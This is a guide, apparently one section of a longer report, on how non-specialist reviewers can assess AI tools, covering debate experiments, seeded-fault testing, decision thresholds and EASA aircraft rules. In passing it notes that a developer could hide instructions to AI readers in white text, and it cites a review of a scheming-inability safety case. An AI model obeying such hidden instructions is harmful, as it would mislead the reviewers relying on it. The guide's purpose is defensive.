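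Judges might still recognise a bad study without being able to explain the terms. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested this in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, using an imaginary sexual harassment case in which an expert witness wanted to present research on whether sexually suggestive material affected how men behaved towards women at work. Each judge read one version of the study, which either was sound, had no control group for comparison, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the result.

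The judges would have admitted the sound study 17% of the time, the study without a control group 11%, the confounded one 17% and the one open to experimenter bias 24%. Neither the quality of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal had a statistically significant effect on these decisions.

Scientific training helped a little. Trained judges rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did, but they were no better at judging the other two flaws. This supports giving the hospital's reviewers some basic training, though not as a substitute for a specialist.

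Lawyers and jurors did not correct the judges' mistakes. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes an experiment in which 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude the expert's evidence, regardless of its quality. Cross-examination by a scientifically informed lawyer helped mock jurors notice a missing control group, but not a test that gave unreliable results. In *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, Levett and Kovera found that hearing an opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the experts but no better at spotting the flaw. In one later experiment, which had a better result, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws and their consequences to jurors.

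The evidence on cross-examination is also mixed. In the mock trials reported in *Individual versus group decision making*, cross-examination that highlighted the flaws made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the science, partly because it made their discussion more productive. Earlier experiments without discussion may have missed this benefit.

These experiments concern psychology, and the participants worked from short written descriptions. A hospital's reviewers have weeks and can question the specialist and ask for the data. They should do better than the participants, but they should not expect to spot a bad analysis just by reading it carefully.

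### Experiments on debate

To help people supervise models that know more than they do, AI researchers have tested a more structured use of opposing experts, called debate. Two advisers argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong in half of cases. The advisers in all the experiments below were AI models.

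Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the AI advisers could read. The advisers argued for three rounds, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. When the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

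This set-up suits debate very well because the judge mainly lacks facts that a quotation can supply. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, but it beat letting the judge answer alone only on some tasks. They thought consultancy was probably easy to beat because its adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

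Newer experiments have tested people who start with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and went from 51% to 49% with one adviser.

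That is a real improvement, but 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. Participants' confidence was only somewhat useful as a guide to whether they were right. In a larger pool of participants who had read a debate, answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but these made up little more than a quarter of all answers.

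The same study had mixed results with AI judges. Debate improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but significantly reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Both models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that debate could make a judge less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another could criticise it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five combinations of models, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, where debate did not help,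 the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism rather than check it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, because one independent critique provided most of the benefit.

| Experiment | Judges | Result with one adviser | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | People | 78% right, against 60% unaided | 88% right |
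| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | People | Down 1.3% | Up 6.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | People | From 51% to 49% | From 41% to 58% |
| Elasky and colleagues, code and logic | AI models | The baseline for comparison | Better in three of five combinations |

Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and code and logic problems have answers a computer can check. Still, the explanation fits the court experiments, where an opposing expert helped when jurors could follow the flaw step by step. The hospital may get more from one good critique with page references than from a long argument between two specialists in a meeting.

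### Ways to test a specialist

Before relying on a specialist, the hospital can create a small track record for them. The imaging manager could prepare ten pairs of patient lists and plant shared patients in about half of them, some with misspelt names or altered identity numbers. The manager knows the answers without being an expert, so Goldman's problem does not arise for these questions. Someone who guessed would get at least eight of the ten right only about 5% of the time. But ten questions are too few to show that a specialist who scores nine is better than one who scores eight.

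It is also worth asking how sure the specialist is of each answer. If the specialist gives a probability $p_i$ that pair $i$ shares patients, and $o_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not, the average error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A confident mistake raises the score sharply: saying 90% when the answer is no scores 0.81 on that question, against 0.01 when the answer is yes. A specialist who is often right but never unsure could therefore score badly, which a non-specialist needs to know before accepting a confident opinion. A good score is evidence only of the skill tested. To test whether someone can draw out a chatbot's dangerous abilities, the hospital would need a model with a known hidden ability, which few hospitals could build.

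The lead reviewer should collect specialists' opinions in writing before they talk to each other, just as with the team's own doubts. Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion among people who had read a debate. When they combined individual answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Some of the same people also discussed the question in groups, but their individual accuracy did not improve (63% before the discussion and 62% after it). Discussion can still help explain why people disagree, once their first answers are on record. Specialists disagree even on expert committees, so the lead reviewer should not dismiss a lone dissenter.

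For an important question, the hospital can commission an opposing report from a second specialist, who should receive the data and the question but not, at first, the other specialist's conclusion. After forming an independent view, the second specialist can read the first report and write the best case against it. To avoid making the team distrust both specialists, the opposing report should show each alleged flaw in the data and explain how it changes the result. A lay reader can use "These 14 patients are in both lists, and here is the result without them" much more easily than "The split is methodologically weak."

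Finally, the lead reviewer can ask each specialist what finding would change their mind, and get the answer in writing before anyone looks for that finding. Suppose the specialist who considers the overlap harmless agrees that it would matter if the tool failed to meet the hospital's limit once those patients were excluded. The hospital's statistician can check this. If the tool flagged all 14 of those patients' bleeds, excluding them leaves 78 flagged out of 86, with a 95% interval from about 83% to 95%. The lower end is now below the hospital's limit of 85%, so the overlap matters by the specialist's own standard. If the other specialist would accept the tool after a good result on new patients, a test on the hospital's own scans could show whether it meets that condition.

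The hospital also learns something useful if a specialist says that nothing could change their mind. But some good judgements rest on several findings, so an answer such as "several small problems together" is acceptable if the specialist lists them.

### Explanations that mislead

Some developers supply explanations of the model's output. The scan tool might colour the parts of the image that most affected its score, or come with a simple description such as "the software looks for bright areas typical of fresh blood". Reviewers find such explanations attractive because they seem to show the model's reasoning without any mathematics.

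An explanation can match a model's outputs very closely and still be wrong about what caused them. In "How do I fool you?" (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed this with a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They built explanations that replaced both with related information, and these explanations could mislead experts in the field into trusting the model.

The scan tool could have the same problem without any dishonesty. Suppose the model responds to a faint mark left by one scanner instead of the bleed. The rule about bright areas might still predict its output for 950 of 1,000 scans, because bleeds and marks usually occur together. A developer could truthfully report that the explanation is 95% faithful. The other 50 scans would reveal the mistake, so reviewers should ask for results on scans that have only the bleed or only the mark. A specialist could also remove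 the mark from some images, leave the bleed, and see whether the scores change.

Technical knowledge does not fully protect people from trusting or misreading a model's explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more about tools for explaining models. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The hospital should therefore ask its specialist how a chart would have looked if the model were faulty. If it would have looked the same, the chart is no evidence that the model is sound.

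Chatbots add a further difficulty because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, which is a reason to be wary of such explanations. A reviewer of the discharge letters learns more by changing one fact in the patient's record and checking whether the draft changes correctly than by asking the chatbot why it wrote what it did.

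### AI assistants for reviewers

Reviewers can also use a language model to read the developer's file. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this kind of use to consultancy, because in both cases one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Advisers in consultancy experiments are told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary assistant is not, so it should be right more often, which can make its mistakes harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which covers two studies of people supervising AI, describes how hard it is to help judges who see answers from a system they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

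*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering, including 14 on safety cases and their defeaters. The models could quickly suggest hazards, possible failures and objections to an argument. But they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, made unstated assumptions and proposed weak remedies. Many of the tests used public examples that may have been in the models' training data, and only a few concerned medical devices.

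For the scan tool, an assistant could compare the number of scans reported in each document, list each mention of an exclusion, and look for missing version numbers or dates. It could also draft objections for the team to consider. But it could not account for the hospital's change of image software last spring unless somebody mentioned it.

The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa for its staff in 2025. Medical Device Network reports that Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude and that some observers inside the agency said it "confidently hallucinates", meaning it presented invented information as fact. Elsa's public data stopped at April 2024. Acacia Parks, an adviser to a research company, thought the risk was limited because a human reviewer still had to sign off and would notice if expected validation data were missing. William Soliman, who heads an accreditation body, worried that AI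 could overlook important details that a person would catch.

None of them gave an error rate, so these comments cannot show whether Elsa improved reviews. Language models have also become much better since then. Parks's point about sign-off is reassuring only if the reviewer reads the relevant parts of the file. She also said that reviewers who cannot find something will conclude that it is not there. If an assistant does the searching, the agency could send back a good application because the assistant missed the validation data, or approve a bad one because it missed a note about excluded scans.

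Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that every item from a model should come with a link to its source, its assumptions and a record of the expert's decision. They would treat any risk score from the model as a suggestion for an expert to review. These are sensible requirements, although the group has so far only outlined how it would test the whole system. A hospital can start with some simpler checks:

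- Plant faults in an old file and count how many the assistant finds. Even if it catches each fault 90% of the time, it has only a 28% chance of catching all of 12 independent faults.
- Require a page number and an exact quotation for each finding, then look them up. A real quotation can still be misleading, so someone should read the paragraphs around it.
- Search by hand whenever the assistant reports that something is absent, because there is no quotation to check. For excluded scans, try words such as "removed", "unreadable" and "unsuitable".
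- Ask again with different wording, and ask for the best case against the first answer.
- Look for hidden text. A developer could put instructions to AI readers in white letters on a white page, and converting the file to plain text would reveal them.

Using several assistants helps most if they run on different models. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven AI judges from 58% to 64%. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%, a drop that could have been chance. The researchers had given these judges true or false beliefs beforehand, so a hospital's assistants may behave differently. But Goldman's point about independence also applies here, and two products with different names may run on the same model. An assistant that helps the hospital review the discharge letter chatbot should not run on the same model as the chatbot,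 since the two could have the same blind spots.

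## Reaching a decision and checking the quality of the review

The hospital's team now has the company's answers, two specialists' opinions and its own list of doubts. It has options other than yes or no.

### Six possible decisions

| Decision | Finding that leads to it | Example from the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports the whole claim, and no remaining doubt could change the answer | The tool meets both limits on plenty of the hospital's recent scans |
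| Accept for a narrower use | The evidence supports the claim only for some patients or settings | The test had only 12 bleeds in patients with earlier brain surgery, so the hospital excludes them |
| Accept with conditions | The evidence supports the claim, and the hospital can control or monitor the remaining doubts | Staff count missed bleeds every month |
| Ask for more evidence | Somebody could fill the gap in a reasonable time | The false alarm rate could be on either side of 10% |
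| Refuse | The evidence contradicts the claim, or the company will not fill a serious gap | The tool flags 70% of bleeds in a large local test |
| Declare the team unable to judge | The team lacks the skill or access to tell whether the evidence is good | Nobody can check the patient lists |

On the company's file alone, the team should ask for more evidence.

Financial auditors have long had a formal way to say that they cannot judge a set of accounts. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), from Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA, calls it a disclaimer of opinion. Auditors must use one when they cannot get enough evidence and the possible errors could affect the accounts as a whole. If the gap is serious but confined to one part, they give a "qualified" opinion, which accepts the accounts except for that part. They give an "adverse" opinion when they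 have the evidence and know that the accounts are badly wrong.

The standard also covers managers who restrict access after the audit has begun. The auditor must ask them to lift the restriction, tell the board if they refuse, and look for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor must withdraw or, where that is impossible, issue a disclaimer with reasons. A report with a disclaimer must not also give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts. A hospital should adopt the same rule, because otherwise a salesperson may quote the hospital's praise for the installation software without mentioning that nobody could assess the model.

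A team that is not allowed to say "we cannot tell" will probably approve the tool, because it has found nothing wrong. If the team does say this, the tool must stay unapproved. Otherwise a developer would benefit from sending a file that nobody can understand. The hospital still gains from keeping this outcome separate from a refusal, because the remedy is different. The hospital needs a specialist or better access, and the company may not need to change the tool.

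### The costs of the two possible mistakes

When the evidence is weak, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. For the highest-risk medical devices in the United States, the burden is on the maker, who must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. According to FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019), this means valid scientific evidence that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The agency can accept more uncertainty about some devices for life-threatening conditions that lack good treatments, and can require further studies after approval. But the evidence must still meet that standard at the time of approval.

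How sure a reviewer needs to be depends on how serious each possible mistake would be. Medical trials commonly allow a 5% chance of declaring a useless treatment effective and a 10% or 20% chance of missing a useful one. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls these values arbitrary and objects that they ignore the relative seriousness of the two errors. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) describes the alternative of assigning one loss to rejecting a good device and another to passing a faulty one, then choosing the threshold with the lowest expected loss.

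For a single decision this takes one line of algebra. Let $p$ be the probability that the tool works, $G$ the gain from using it if it does, and $L$ the loss from using it if it does not. Accepting is better than refusing when

$$pG > (1-p)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The hospital could measure gains and losses in hours of waiting by patients with a bleed. Suppose that:

- 200 of the next 10,000 scans show a bleed.
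- The tool flags 184 of them if it works, but only 100 if the hospital's new image software confuses it. Nobody has tested this, so the team gives each possibility an even chance.
- A radiologist reaches each flagged bleed 20 minutes sooner than without the tool.
- Each missed bleed waits six minutes longer if radiologists read unflagged scans as promptly as they can, or an hour longer if they start to treat those scans as clean.

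| Extra wait for a missed bleed | Tool works | Tool fails on the new images | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 60 hours saved | 23 hours saved | 42 hours saved |
| One hour | 45 hours saved | 67 hours lost | 11 hours lost |

The decision depends on how quickly radiologists read the scans that the tool doesn't flag. If they keep reading them promptly, even the faulty tool saves time overall, so the hospital should accept it however likely it is to be faulty. If a missed bleed waits an extra hour, the team needs to be at least 60% sure that the tool works before accepting it. If the team is only 50% sure, it should accept the tool only if the extra wait is less than about 49 minutes. The hospital may therefore learn more by watching how long unflagged scans wait during a night shift than by debating another percentage point of sensitivity.

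The calculation leaves out the price of the tool and counts every minute of waiting as equally harmful. One very long wait can do more damage than many short ones, which is a reason to be stricter. The total also doesn't show that 100 patients would wait longer if the tool failed.

Asking for more evidence may be better than accepting or refusing. In the bottom row, a reliable local test would let the hospital buy the tool only if it worked. The hospital would then have an even chance of saving 45 hours, or about 23 hours on average, minus whatever it loses while waiting for the result.

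For a general-purpose model that might cause a catastrophe, the loss $L$ can be far larger than the gain $G$. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the reviewer needs to be 99.9% sure that the model is safe. Tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to justify that much confidence.

A lenient threshold also attracts worse products. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyses this for drug trials. If a trial costs a company $C$, approval is worth $R$, and a useless drug has a chance $\alpha$ of passing, the company expects to make $\alpha R - C$ from submitting one, which is a profit whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $C/R$. If the trial costs $1 million and approval is worth $20 million, submitting a useless drug is profitable when its chance of passing is above 5%. Running software on old scans costs far less than a drug trial, so a regulator of AI tools may need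 to make it much harder for a useless product to pass.

### Writing the decision down

Suppose the hospital runs the tool on 10,000 of its own past scans and decides to buy it. Its record could look like this:

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept with conditions, for a narrower use than the company proposed |
| Claim as accepted | Version 2.3, at its factory threshold, flags at least 85% of bleeds and at most 10% of bleed-free scans. This covers adult emergency patients on our two scanner models who have never had brain surgery. |
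| Evidence relied on | Our own test, in which the tool flagged 184 of 200 bleeds (95% interval 87% to 95%) and 882 of 9,800 bleed-free scans (8.4% to 9.6%). We did not rely on the company's test, because some patients were also in the training data. |
| Open defeaters | Only 50 of the 200 bleeds date from after the change of image software. The tool flagged 45 of them (79% to 96%), so it may miss our limit on current images. |
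| Who accepts this risk, and why | The medical director, because a radiologist reads every scan and the monthly count would reveal a large drop |
| Conditions | Radiologists read unflagged scans as promptly as they can. No more than 1 in 100 patients with a bleed waits over an hour. The imaging manager reports missed bleeds and waiting times each month. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after installation |
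| Events that reopen the review | A new version or threshold, a change to the scanners or their software, a new use, a breach of the waiting limit, or five missed bleeds in a month |

An unresolved defeater need not block approval, but someone with authority must accept it by name. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers check whether someone has assessed, communicated and accepted each remaining risk. It also recommends asking the developer which part of its case is weakest, preferably after the reviewers have formed their own opinion. Here the weakest part is the result on those 50 recent bleeds.

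The team should check that its triggers would work. If the hospital sees about 17 bleeds a month and the tool catches 92% of them, a trigger set at five or more misses a month would go off by chance in about one month in 100. If the tool began to miss half the bleeds, the trigger would go off in 98% of months. But if the tool still caught 80%, the trigger would go off in only about one month in four, so the team should also check the running total every quarter.

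The hospital should reopen its review whenever the model is updated, even if a regulator approved the plan for such updates in advance, because the regulator did not test the new version on this hospital's scans. For general-purpose models, the DeepMind review adds other triggers, including a jump in abilities, wider deployment and new information about threats. It criticises DeepMind for not tying its four-month limit to measurable criteria. A hospital that buys the discharge letter chatbot needs a contract that guarantees notice of updates, or it will not know when its approval has lapsed.

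### Planting faults and repeating reviews

The hospital can use planted errors, called seeded faults, to test its own team as well as its AI assistants, but good ones are hard to write. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too obvious to separate good systems from bad ones, so Litvak had to delete important information as well as insert mistakes. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

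An AI model judged whether each finding matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of the matches by hand. The test also did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the best system's 512 comments on the ten papers were wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with false alarms. For each paper, it uses one clean copy and three altered copies with four planted errors each, graded as subtle, clear or blatant. Planting few errors in each copy makes the altered papers more realistic.

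The hospital could do the same with an old file. It might change a patient count in one copy and delete the note about the ten unreadable scans in another. The person who plants the faults should keep a list of them, take no part in the review, and make sure that no altered file reaches anyone making a real decision. A team that finds six of ten planted faults in one exercise could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the hospital needs to combine results from several files.

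In a blind repeat review, a second team receives the same file without knowing what the first one decided. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, in effect combined this with seeded faults. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), its testimony to Congress, describes how staff invented a surgical device and a company to make it, then sent a research plan to three of the independent boards that approve experiments on people. One board thought the plan "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after minor edits. The plan falsely stated that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board didn't check this, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance. An employee of the second board called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

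The investigators chose boards with relatively light initial paperwork, so the result does not show how often boards fail. But as in the NeurIPS experiments, the decision depended heavily on who received the file. When two teams disagree, the hospital should compare their reasons as well as their decisions, because the teams may accept different amounts of risk without either being wrong.

### Estimating how many faults remain

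Nobody knows how many natural faults a real file contains, but two reviewers can estimate the number if they work separately. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. A biologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later counts the marked animals in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, the 10 on the second list are half of the total, so

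$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different faults, which leaves about 4.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of software with 30 faults and compared six versions of the method. They preferred one with a correction for small numbers, which gives $13 \times 11 / 7 - 1 \approx 19.4$ here. They cared mainly about whether the estimate led to the right choice between passing a document and inspecting it again, and even a poor estimate often did. If inspectors find 20 of 30 faults and the method estimates a total of only 24, they will think they found 83% when they actually found 67%. Both figures exceed the 57% that an average inspection achieves, so the document would pass either way.

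That reasoning suits software with many small defects better than the scan tool, where one undetected leak of test data could matter more than a dozen missing dates. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used NASA professionals' inspections of documents with known defects, and found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The estimates tended to be too low.

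Shared blind spots help to explain this. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the chances that the two reviewers find fault $i$. On average, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat N \approx \frac{\sum a_i \sum b_i}{\sum a_i b_i}$$

If the same faults are hard for both reviewers to find, their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The number of shared faults is the denominator of the estimate, so the estimate falls. For example, suppose a file has 12 easy faults, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 12 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer will find about 12 faults, with about 10 in common, so the estimate will be about 15. Together they will have found about 14 faults, so they will think about one remains, when there are really about ten.

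The estimate leaves out faults that neither reviewer can find. If the file with an estimated 20 faults also has five that only a machine learning specialist would recognise, the two lists will look the same, and so the estimate will not change. The estimate will also be too low if the reviewers talk to each other before finishing their lists. It will be too high if they are given different subjects, because their lists will hardly overlap. A hospital using this method should therefore have two people read the same part of the file with the same instructions, and treat the result as a rough minimum.

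Planting faults can produce a similar estimate. If the team finds six of ten planted faults and nine real ones, there may be about 15 real faults in total. Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If so, this estimate is also too low.

### Signs that a review has failed

A hospital can collect every signature a review requires and still learn nothing about the tool. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people even when the reassurance is unwarranted. They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

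One sign that a review may have been a formality is that its findings changed nothing in the company's original claim. The lead reviewer can check this by comparing the original with the accepted claim for differences in the wording, the patients covered or the conditions.

It is also a bad sign if every answer came from the developer's summary. Reviewers should record which document supports each answer, and some of those documents should be patient lists, test records or the hospital's own results. The board that approved the fictional device accepted the company's word on a fact it could have looked up.

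Finally, the lead can ask each member to independently write down the weakest point in the case for the tool. Their answers may reasonably differ. If nobody can name a weak point, they probably have not understood the argument well enough to approve it.

A very good file may pass a careful review unchanged, so the lack of changes is only weak evidence of a poor review. The hospital can test the same team by giving it a copy of another good file with faults added. If the team also approves that copy without changes, the hospital should reopen the original review.

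## What aircraft certification shows

The hospital had to put together most of its review process itself. Aviation authorities have had decades to develop theirs, and they employ engineers full-time to question manufacturers. Airliners are also very safe. Nobody can say how much of that safety comes from reviewing designs, because pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also contribute, but aviation is still the obvious place to look for a method that works.

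### How regulators approve aircraft software

A manufacturer starts by asking what would happen if a function failed. The worst plausible effect sets the function's assurance level, which determines how much evidence the regulator wants about the software. The main standard for that evidence is DO-178C. An international committee wrote it, and both the FAA and EASA accept it, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

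| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The objectives concern the work behind the software, including its requirements, reviews and tests. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of that work.

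Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can demonstrate such a rate for software by testing. The standard therefore requires more careful work at the higher levels instead of a measured failure rate. This assumes that careful work produces reliable software, and decades of flight experience support that assumption for conventional programs.

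Much of the evidence links each requirement, such as an altitude alarm, to its code and tests. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements and ask why a piece of code is there if no requirement calls for it. Coverage reports show which parts of the code the tests never ran. If every simulated flight stayed above the alarm's altitude, the report would show that nobody had tested the alarm.

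None of this works well for a trained model. Engineers cannot break "recognise a runway" down into smaller written requirements and link them to the weights, because the training images specify the task instead. Coverage no longer shows how thorough the tests were, because every input passes through the whole network and a single test case can produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

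Developers train models on powerful computers, then convert them to run on the much smaller ones in an aircraft, and the conversion can change the results. A non-specialist reviewer can ask whether the final tests were run on the aircraft's own hardware.

### EASA's levels and limits

EASA keeps the usual steps for the aircraft system as a whole and adds a second cycle for the data and the training. Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for that cycle and sorts AI systems by how much authority they have.

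| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies information or suggestions | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out some actions | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
| 3 | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Monitors from a distance, or is not involved |

In one of EASA's Level 2 examples, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude. EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that process information without a link to a decision.

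The AI level is separate from the assurance level. A system that only makes suggestions can still be dangerous if a pilot has no time to question them. EASA uses both levels to decide how much evidence a developer must provide. For example, it expects training and test data to be strictly independent for more critical systems, but might allow limited overlap for a low-criticality system.

For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in any component at assurance level A or B, because operating experience is limited and there is no agreement yet on how to meet some of the objectives at those levels. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, to level D. Developers must freeze the model at approval, and they cannot claim a lower assurance level for the learned part just because it is one part of a larger system. Under these terms, a company could not get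 approval for a neural network that moves an airliner's control surfaces.

After approval, the system has to keep checking that its inputs are within the declared conditions and that it still performs well. It must also record data for continuous safety monitoring and for accident investigators. If the developer cannot explain the model well enough to meet every objective, EASA expects the developer to reduce the remaining risk in some other way, for example with a conventional backup system.

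### Three objectives and who can check them

Suppose a company makes a camera system that finds the runway and helps the pilot line up with it, much like one of EASA's test cases. Three of the objectives show how the work could be divided.

| EASA objective | What a reviewer can verify without machine learning training | What a specialist has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Define the conditions that the model must handle (DA-03) | Whether the list includes what pilots actually meet, such as low sun or snow on the runway | Whether it includes the image properties that affect the model |
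| Keep training, validation and test data separate and independent (DM-06) | Whether any flight appears in more than one set, and whether ten sample images lead back to the flights that recorded them | Whether the sets have less visible links, such as the same simulator software |
| Put a number on how much worse the model could do in use (LM-04) | How many separate landings the number rests on, and whether they cover the declared conditions | Whether the calculation suits the model |

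For the first objective, EASA wants both people who know the aircraft system and people who know the model to review the list of conditions. It suggests dividing the conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. If the company lists six conditions, such as brightness and blur, and divides each into five ranges, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ boxes, one for each combination of ranges. Even with 100,000 images, there would be only about six per box on average, and many boxes would probably be empty. A pilot can look at the empty boxes and say which ones matter.

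The second objective is easy to meet formally without achieving its purpose. EASA says the test set for safety-related uses should have no data point in common with the other two sets. But a camera that takes 30 images a second records 3,600 of them in a two-minute approach. If the company shuffled these images and divided them between the sets, no image would appear twice, yet the model would be tested on views nearly identical to ones it had trained on. The scan tool had the same problem with shared patients. A reviewer can find it by asking for the flight numbers of the images in each set.

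The third objective looks the most forbidding. EASA asks for a "generalisation bound", which limits the gap $G$ between the model's error rate in training and in operation. A classic result says that, except with probability $\delta$,

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is. With a million examples, $\delta$ at 5% and a very simple model with $d = 10$, the gap is at most 1.1 percentage points. For a neural network with $d = 100{,}000$, the same formula gives 55 points, which is useless. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of data.

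It accepts that developers can for now calculate a bound from the test set instead. One standard version, for $n$ independent test cases, does not depend on the model at all:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 independent cases, the true error rate is unlikely to be more than 1.2 points above the measured one. But if the 10,000 images came from only 100 landings, the effective value of $n$ may be closer to 100, which would widen the margin to 12 points. A reviewer who could not derive either formula can still count the landings. These margins also partly explain why EASA excludes the most critical functions. A margin of 1.2 points may be tolerable for a suggestion that the pilot can ignore, but it is far too large to show that a critical function meets a limit of one in a billion.

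In its 2024 paper, EASA also asks for awareness training for regulators and inspectors. That training should be enough for the checks in the middle column of the table, as long as the authority has someone else to do the checks in the right-hand column.

### Rules and standards still in draft

The 2024 paper is guidance, and binding European rules have yet to follow. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded as of September.

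A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), but had not appeared by September. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on the 2024 paper, so an inspector who learns that paper's objectives now is unlikely to be wasting effort.

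EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic). EASA is therefore exploring systems that operate without a person present, although it does not yet have final rules for systems that assist a person.

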